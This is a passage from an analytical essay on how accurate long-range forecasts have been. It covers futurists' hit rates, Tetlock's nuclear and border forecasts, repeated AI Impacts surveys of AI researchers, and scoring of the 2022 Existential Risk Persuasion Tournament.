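The 95 predictions are also a biased sample of opinion. People are more likely to publish a date if it is surprising, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* finds that this favours early dates. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey medians were roughly a decade later. The 15 failures all concern one event, so they amount to far fewer than 15 independent tests. The collection shows that several prominent people named dates that were far too early, but it can't show how well calibrated they or their field were.

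Long-range forecasts on other subjects have many of the same problems. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts. He also commissioned a new study but learned little from it.

Many of the forecasts he found were too vague to judge. One forecaster predicted in 1964 that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check, such as one from 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and nobody had made simple forecasts of the same events, such as trend extrapolations, to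 show how hard they were to predict. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because most exercises had no plan to check the answers. Where one method did better than another, the exercises were seldom designed in a way that showed why. Even a sound record of old forecasts might be little guide to the accuracy of today's forecasters, who use different methods and training.

Predictions made without probabilities can be graded only by hit rate. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a hit rate that Arb Research calculated, at his request, for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The graders used only the writers' non-fiction, searching 475 files that covered about a third of it. They marked each prediction correct, incorrect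 or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

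The hit rates leave out ambiguous predictions. Counting them as misses would lower the rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, rates the writers' predictions as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky thought this was good enough to support his argument that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously, though he admits there is no clear benchmark for a good score. The exercise is also a weak test of timing, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb usually assigned them the writer's average horizon.

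Hit rates depend heavily on the grader. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. The blogger Dan Luu graded the same list and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

A hit rate also doesn't show whether forecasters had poor judgement or were overconfident. A 2002 assessment found that about 45% of the predictions in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* were accurate. Muehlhauser thinks the two were 90–95% confident, which would make them badly calibrated. If they had given each prediction a 45% probability, the same predictions would have been well calibrated. Karnofsky thinks people generally get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but express far too much confidence in them.

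### Nuclear weapons and borders

Some long-range forecasts came with probabilities. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each person gave the chance that various countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions.

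Experts were people who had worked or published on the subject. There were 15 on nuclear proliferation across the two years and nine on borders. The table compares them with the remaining forecasters, who were highly educated generalists, using Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" forecaster assigns every country a probability equal to the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

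| Subject | Years ahead | How often it happened | Base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse at longer ranges, partly because changes are more common over 25 years than over five, and very rare events are easy to score well on. Dividing the experts' error by a base-rate forecaster's error adjusts for this. The nuclear experts' error was about a third of the base-rate forecaster's at ten years and about half at 25. For borders, the experts' error rose from about two-thirds of the base-rate forecaster's to nearly nine-tenths over the same range. Accuracy still fell with distance after this adjustment,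 but at 25 years the nuclear experts remained well ahead of the base rate, while the border experts had little advantage left.

The nuclear experts' advantage was mostly in discrimination, meaning they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. Both groups were about equally well calibrated. Expertise didn't help at all in predicting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest the difference arises because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists know of fewer lasting principles that govern when borders move.

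The evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success rests on three countries. The forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, spent about a minute on each country and gave a probability of zero in 65% of their answers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period calm. The result is still enough to reject the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead.

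### From slow politics to fast technology

That result is hard to apply to AI. Over 25 years, a forecaster who always predicted no change would have been right about 88% of the nuclear questions and 77% of the border questions, so the skill lay in picking out the few exceptions. AI forecasters mostly agree that AI will change a great deal, but they have to judge how fast. The nuclear experts could also rely on the same physics throughout, whereas most AI researchers in 1997 worked on methods quite unlike today's.

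Tetlock's most relevant question may be one about nuclear war, which, like AGI, had no recent precedent to provide a base rate. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if such a war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which had the better record doesn't help with the longer forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity that raised the same problem for AI.

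If a risk is 10% over five years and stays constant, it should be 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. The probabilities that Tetlock's forecasters gave for longer periods tended to rise more slowly than this, as if they had anchored on their first answer. A timeline survey that asks about several dates in a row might produce curves that are too flat for the same reason.

### When the error changes sign

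Most of the old errors came from predicting AI too early. Simon's predicted date of 1985 is already at least 41 years too early. Kurzweil made the same kind of error in 1999. About half of his predictions for 2009 came true, but his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky judges that Kurzweil was too aggressive overall. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Lifland and other forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, and most of the groups that Todd compared expected too little progress in 2025 and 2026.

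This makes it risky to correct forecasts by a constant. In 2020, someone who had studied past forecasts carefully could reasonably have added ten years to published dates, about the gap that AI Impacts found between statements and surveys. But the forecasts for the four invented milestones in the first section were already five years too late on average. Adding ten years would make them 15 years too late on average and raise their mean squared error about sevenfold, from 31.5 to 231.5.

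Some of the change in sign comes from which predictions can be checked. Until human-level AI exists, predictions of its date can be shown to be too early but not too late. Recent reviews tend to look only at milestones that AI has reached, which makes forecasts look too late. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the 50-year median in Michie's survey will have been too early by only a decade or two, a much smaller error than Simon's.

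The errors also concern different things. Simon predicted machines that could do all human work, while the recent misses are mostly about benchmarks and other specific abilities. A forecaster could predict too late a date for a mathematics test and too early a date for AGI. Computers beat the world chess champion, for example, decades before they could do most other intellectual work. Forecasters whose benchmark predictions were two years too late have a good reason to move their next benchmark forecasts two years earlier, but a much weaker reason to move their AGI date by the same amount.

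A constant correction also works only while forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Someone who in 2024 shifted every forecast to an earlier date would have done well in the fast period that followed, but would do badly if progress then stalled. A record that covers only a fast period can't show whether a forecaster would see a stall coming.

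## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid two faults of the old predictions because respondents state probabilities and the organisers choose whom to ask, so the sample doesn't depend on who wanted to publish a date. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the longest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each put nearly identical questions to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the next two. In October 2025 Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, but the organisation had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

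| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The first two rounds went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added four more venues. Each round invites a new set of authors, whereas LEAP questions the same panel repeatedly. In 2019, during the six-year gap between the first two rounds, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Respondents' median forecast for a similar target was 2060.

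### From three answers to one curve

Every timing question comes in two versions, and chance decides which one a respondent sees. The "fixed-probabilities" version asks in how many years the event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The "fixed-years" version asks how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40, because of a slip in 2016 that the team has kept for consistency.)

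Either version gives three points on a respondent's cumulative curve. Analysts fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that starts at zero, to those points. They then average the respondents' curves year by year. They record an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

The averaged curve can cross 50% at a date that is nobody's median. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, although neither expects it around 2047. The curve therefore combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023 only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

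### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample didn't cause the jump, since in 2023 respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues gave HLMI dates about three months apart.

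After accounting for the seven years that passed without HLMI, both the 10% date and the median were earlier in the third survey than the first survey implied. The 10% date moved from 2025 to 2027, but if researchers had learned nothing else in that time, the 2016 curve would have implied a 10% date of roughly 2031 and a median in the mid-2060s.

Forecasts for narrower tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 now had later dates.

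Part of that reversal comes from the form of the question. Respondents estimate how many years remain, so they can't date a task to the past. Four of the 18 tasks had 2016 medians that fell before the 2023 survey, so their dates could only move later, regardless of progress in AI. Four more had medians in 2024, which left almost no room to move earlier. The later dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about narrow tasks.

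### Two dates for nearly the same event

In all three rounds, the forecast date for full automation of labour was more than 60 years after the date for HLMI. The combined forecasts in 2023 also put the automation of two individual jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, later than HLMI, although HLMI would by definition be able to do both.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but the questions differ. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the full automation question, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs could be automated and name one likely to be among the last, and thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may think of physical work only when a question mentions occupations. Others may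 read "automation" as meaning that employers have adopted the machines, despite an instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

A third method gave an estimate close to the one for HLMI. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it. If each area kept the same pace, the median time remaining would be 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is a crude check, because human-level performance in most research areas doesn't add up to human-level performance at everything.

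Whether the survey asks for a year or a probability matters almost as much. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities version, which asks for a year, gave a forecast of 2040 for HLMI, while the fixed-years version, which asks for a probability, gave 2057. The published forecast of 2047 weights the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

These differences make it hard to call any of the dates calibrated. The two versions went to random halves of the same population, so both halves must have had the same knowledge on average. If one half systematically gives higher probabilities for the same events, at most one half's probabilities can match how often those events happen. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is as much of a problem. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but their answers on full automation imply only about 15% by that year. If both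 arrive by then, the HLMI forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25 and the full automation forecast 0.72.

Although the surveys are much poorer evidence of what researchers currently expect, they are good evidence that opinion changed between rounds, because the wording stayed the same. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### Ten milestones from 2016

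The narrow tasks allow a test of accuracy because many of their forecast dates have passed. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The table lists ten tasks with fairly clear definitions, in order of forecast date.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | First documented achievement | Error |
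|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new *Angry Birds* levels | Mid-2019 | None by February 2023 | At least 3½ years late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | July 2019 | 6 months early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | None by February 2023 | At least a year late |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players half the time | Mid-2022 | None by February 2023 | At least 6 months late |
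| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | Early 2024 | By February 2023 | At least a year early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Mid-2024 | None by February 2023 | At most 16 months early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Late 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Late 2024 | None by February 2023 | At most 21 months early |
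| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | None by February 2023 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By November 2025 | At least 24 years early |

The forecasts come from Grace and colleagues, and the verdicts for February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 milestones for AI Impacts. The other dates come from well-known systems. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, OpenAI's Codex wrote Python from plain-language descriptions, and DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

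Some milestones may be late more because of the labs' priorities than because of the technology's limits. A task can be feasible even if no one has done it, and few companies have much reason to master *Angry Birds*. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, because many robotics firms would like to sell a machine that folds it quickly.

Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The table fits that pattern, with mathematics as the extreme case. Moving all ten forecasts earlier would make those for Python and the Putnam more accurate and those for laundry and *StarCraft* less accurate. A large shift would still reduce the mean squared error, but only because the 24-year miss contributes more to it than all the others combined.

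Forecasts for mathematics were still far too late in 2023. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Whether that result qualifies is debatable, because the milestone requires the AI to work without human input once it has a list of problems, but even if it doesn't, a date of 2050 still looks much too late.

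### Scoring all 32

Levermore scored every milestone, including those that AI had not reached. He used the fixed-probabilities answers, taking the median respondent's dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. He judged the milestones six and a half years after the survey but compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years, because "feasible" allows a lab one more year to do the work. He rounded each probability down to the nearest of these three levels, so a milestone with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%.

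By his count AI had reached 10 milestones, and the forecasts implied about nine. The Brier score was 0.21. He also tried versions of the constant shift, multiplying every waiting time by the same factor. Multiplying by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Smaller changes also worsened it. In early 2023, then, the researchers' milestone forecasts had no obvious overall bias.

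It is more doubtful that the researchers could tell which milestones would come first. When Levermore reassigned their forecasts to milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest. But he tried only one random arrangement, and it scored worse than average. With his rounded forecasts and his verdicts, the average over all possible arrangements is 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did.

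Giving every milestone the same 29% chance, based only on the researchers' expectation that about nine of the 32 would be met, would have scored 0.22, about as well as their own forecasts. Rounding partly explains this, because it turned 24 of the 32 forecasts into 10% and removed most of the differences between them. Scoring with less rounding might show more skill.

The score also depends on which milestones are judged to have been met. GPT-4 came out two weeks after Levermore published, and it could plausibly have met the milestones for translation and for high-school history essays. Counting both as met would raise the score to 0.26. Levermore thought that between 7 and 15 milestones could reasonably count as met, and warned that accuracy on these questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on HLMI.

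A new scoring could test far more forecasts. In the answers he used, 28 of the 32 milestones had median dates no later than mid-2026. Respondents who saw the fixed-years version gave their first probabilities for ten years ahead, and those forecasts also came due in mid-2026. Comparing the two groups would show which way of asking gives better forecasts, at least for narrow tasks.

### Whether later rounds ordered milestones better

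The constant-shift comparison tests whether the 2023 forecasts are more accurate than the 2022 forecasts moved earlier by a fixed amount. The average move was one year, with a standard deviation of two years. So the 2023 respondents changed the order of the milestones as well as the dates, and the new order could be more or less accurate.

The available data can't show whether the 2023 survey's forecasts are better calibrated than the earlier round's or merely shorter. Levermore's verdicts on which milestones AI had reached stop eight months before the 2023 survey, and a milestone reached by then can't test a forecast made afterwards. For the remaining milestones, people can easily disagree by a year or more about when a translation system became good enough or a song convincing enough, which is as large as the average difference between the two sets of forecasts. The two rounds are also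 so close together in time that most of their errors will be the same.

Among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities version, forecasts of when AI would write a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while forecasts of when it would prove publishable theorems hardly changed. One would expect this pattern from people who had just spent a year with ChatGPT, which wrote fluently but was poor at mathematics. The 2023 forecasts put an AI bestseller about 20 years before an AI solution to a long-standing mathematical problem. AI solved such a problem in 2026, so the bestseller would have had to appear in about 2006 for that gap to be right. Moving every forecast earlier by the same number of years would not correct this error, because the gap would stay the same.

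One pair of tasks can't show that the 2023 order was worse overall, but it suggests that respondents revised their forecasts most for tasks where recent AI progress had impressed them, and the next surprise came on a different task.

### Sixteen minutes and no training

Critics object that most researchers don't answer these surveys, and that those who do answer quickly and have no training in forecasting.

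There is reasonable evidence against large response bias, at least of the kinds organisers can measure. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. About 95% of those who began answering finished. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invited author. Earlier surveys also under-represented senior people. In 2016, respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and non-respondents 4,500, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in 2019.

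Senior researchers' lower response rate probably changed the dates little, since neither citations nor years in the field predicted HLMI forecasts in 2016 or 2023. Where people studied mattered much more. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Both groups published at the same conferences, but their forecasts were so far apart that at least one must have been badly wrong. By 2023 the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, but correcting for that would make the overall median less than a year earlier.

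None of this rules out a bias in opinion that is unrelated to those traits. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample. AI Impacts has a stronger check for its question on human extinction, where people who had barely considered the issue gave the same median as everyone else. That check doesn't cover the forecast dates, which could still be skewed.

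The complaint that respondents rushed has more substance. They spent a median of about 16 minutes on the whole survey. Analysts removed about 3% of the timing answers because they were impossible, giving an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one. The remaining answers still depended heavily on how questions were worded, which suggests that many respondents formed their views while answering.

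Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. Averaging their answers can't remove a mistake that nearly all of them share, such as the belief that research mathematics would be among the last things AI learned to do. Training in probability might have made the answers more consistent, but it is less clear that it would have corrected that belief. Testing this would require trained forecasters and AI experts to answer the same questions.

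## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its results in 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions to trained forecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reverses these two numbers.) The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

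### Stages, prizes and drop-outs

Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined team debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments.

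Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT therefore supplemented its prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, with bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts. The second kind of bonus was related to the reciprocal scoring described earlier.

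Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill did not produce the hoped-for agreement on estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, with the widest disagreement over AI.

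The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. One participant recalled that everything took longer than expected and that teammates usually took more than a week to reply. The experts who remained may have been unusually committed to the subject, and therefore unrepresentative of experts in general.

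### Four AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Its September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores the forecasts on those 38. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, including the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes.

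| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the percentages presumably refer to a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since any exact score is very unlikely. Because the analysts set each threshold at the actual result, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and would average 50% over many questions. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore no sign of error. The superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU is more worrying, because a calibrated forecaster would see an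 upward surprise that large only about one time in 14. Across the three benchmarks, the superforecasters averaged 12% and the experts 30%, both below the 50% expected from a calibrated forecaster.

The Olympiad figures look worse than the others, but the outcome of this question depended more on luck. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If the organisers had set a second problem as hard as the sixth, AI would probably have missed gold, and the question would have stayed open for at least another year.

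The Olympiad question would have been missing from the 2025 results if AI had not yet won gold. It asked for a date, so it could resolve early only if AI won gold early, whereas the benchmark questions had fixed deadlines and would have resolved whatever happened. The tournament also asked when an AI-written book would become a *New York Times* bestseller. Forecasters who expected one too soon will not be penalized until one appears or the analysts score the question as censored. This is the selection problem described earlier, in which milestones that have happened make forecasts look too late. It affects one of the four questions here, and the benchmark results, which it does not affect, also show forecasts that were too late.

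### Why four questions are not four tests

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by 65 to 1 and show that both groups were badly calibrated.

The outcomes were not independent, because the same companies trained the same kind of language model and better models raised all the scores together. MATH and the Olympiad also both test competition mathematics. At the opposite extreme from independence, if a single fast advance in language models would have produced all four results, the chance of all four is the chance of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence then favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The actual strength of the evidence is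 between these extremes. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, four questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

The results support the claim that both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance between 2022 and 2025, and that superforecasters underestimated it by more. They are much weaker evidence about whether either group would underestimate progress in another period, because they cover only one period, in which AI happened to move fast.

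The four surprises, all in the same direction, also can't show that the experts understood AI in more detail. A probability of 9.3% means odds of about 1 to 10. Multiplying each of the superforecasters' four odds by 3.5 gives probabilities of 26%, 21%, 47% and 8%, close to the experts' 21%, 25%, 44% and 9%. Someone with no knowledge of AI could therefore have matched the experts by raising all the superforecasters' odds by the same factor. The experts may well have known more, but these results can't separate knowledge from a general lean towards faster progress.

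The group figures may also be based on very few people. Only nine AI domain experts in the tournament forecast a date for advanced AI, and five answered its main question about AGI.

### A miss that had happened before

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on two of the four benchmarks. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that actual performance was far in the upper tail of AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and from Steinhardt, who drew on knowledge of machine learning, while superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress most. In the second year, the machine learning researchers improved but the superforecasters did not.

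The XPT participants could have learned from the first of these surprises. By July 2022 Lifland had shortened his timelines because he and others had been so wrong about MATH and MMLU, and participants could revise their answers until the end of October. Their final forecasts for both benchmarks were still too low. Most participants may have adjusted their forecasts, which would otherwise have been even lower. But a crude correction for the known bias was available and would have helped. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters have kept underestimating AI every year since.

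The bias was not universal, even on benchmarks. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked Metaculus users a question similar to the tournament's, about how well AI would do on the harder QuALITY questions by January 2025. The crowd's forecast, from 36 forecasters, was too optimistic at 80.6, compared with a result of 69.7. The result depended partly on whether anyone would test a top model on a benchmark that was falling out of use and submit the score.

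An analysis of another Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. If this pattern holds generally, a forecaster should move benchmark dates earlier without assuming that AI will also affect the economy earlier than expected.

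### Hydrogen and captured carbon

The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread much faster than they did.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
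| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The forecasters overestimated air capture by a factor of 32 in one group and 60 in the other, so they did not simply expect too little of technology. Assuming that new technology arrives sooner than people think would have improved their forecasts about AI but made these errors larger.

A likely reason for the difference is that a lab can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, whereas cheap hydrogen needs factories, equipment and customers. Forecasts of AI that involve robots, widespread adoption or economic growth may resemble the hydrogen forecast more than the MATH one. If so, the tournament's results are little reason to predict earlier dates for them.

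The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both climate measures and all four AI questions. They were closer than the experts on climate, where technology stalled, and further off on AI, where it advanced rapidly. This suggests that much of the gap between the groups comes from the superforecasters' habit of predicting modest change rather than from any special knowledge. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups may have expected more change because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field.

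### No change and straight lines

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had almost identical accuracy. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the institute found no statistically significant differences. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So effort or ability of some kind did improve accuracy on these questions.

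The individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that predicted current trends would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Similarly, a prediction of "no change" would have been right for most of the countries in Tetlock's 25-year study.

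The comparison is therefore less damning than it sounds, but also less useful for judging AI forecasts. Predicting no change works very well for nuclear attacks but very badly for MATH scores. An average over 38 questions hides this difference, because a forecaster can do badly on a few AI questions and make up for it on the many where nothing happened. The superforecasters probably did this, since they matched the experts overall despite giving the actual AI results less than half the probability that the experts did. A separate comparison for AI would be more informative, and it should use trend extrapolation as the baseline, because any forecaster can draw a line through past scores.

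Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating trends. The median forecast still put Olympiad gold years away because most participants did.

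### Accuracy now and beliefs about later

The institute designed the tournament partly to find out whether good short-run forecasters hold distinctive views about the distant future. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, that would be a reason to trust those estimates. Nobody can yet tell whether a median timeline forecast of 2033 or 2050 is more accurate, but either date would also gain credibility if the people with the best near-term records clustered around it.

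The institute found that participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of several long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. It also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100, and again found no link between accuracy and any particular view.

A result like this can arise because no relationship exists or because the test is too weak to find one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so sample size alone would hide only a weak relationship. The small number of questions is a bigger problem, because a score based on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. If accuracy on these questions had a correlation of only 0.25 with accuracy on another 38 of the same kind, any correlation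 between true skill and beliefs about risk would appear half its actual size. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, and the study would miss it about half the time.

The number of independent questions is also below 38. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions where the institute counts 172, apparently because the institute treats each deadline as a separate question. Some of the 38 may therefore be closely related, as the AI questions are. The earlier calculations showed that it takes around 100 independent questions to tell individual forecasters apart, so this test was unlikely to reveal anything but a strong link.

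More questions of the same kind might not help, because two people who expected the same MATH score for 2024 receive the same mark for it, however far apart their AGI dates are. The tournament's participants were often in this position, agreeing much more about near-term AI than about AI risk. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts only at long range. They suspect that some participants were looking for evidence to support their existing views, which is easier when the forecasts can't be checked for decades.

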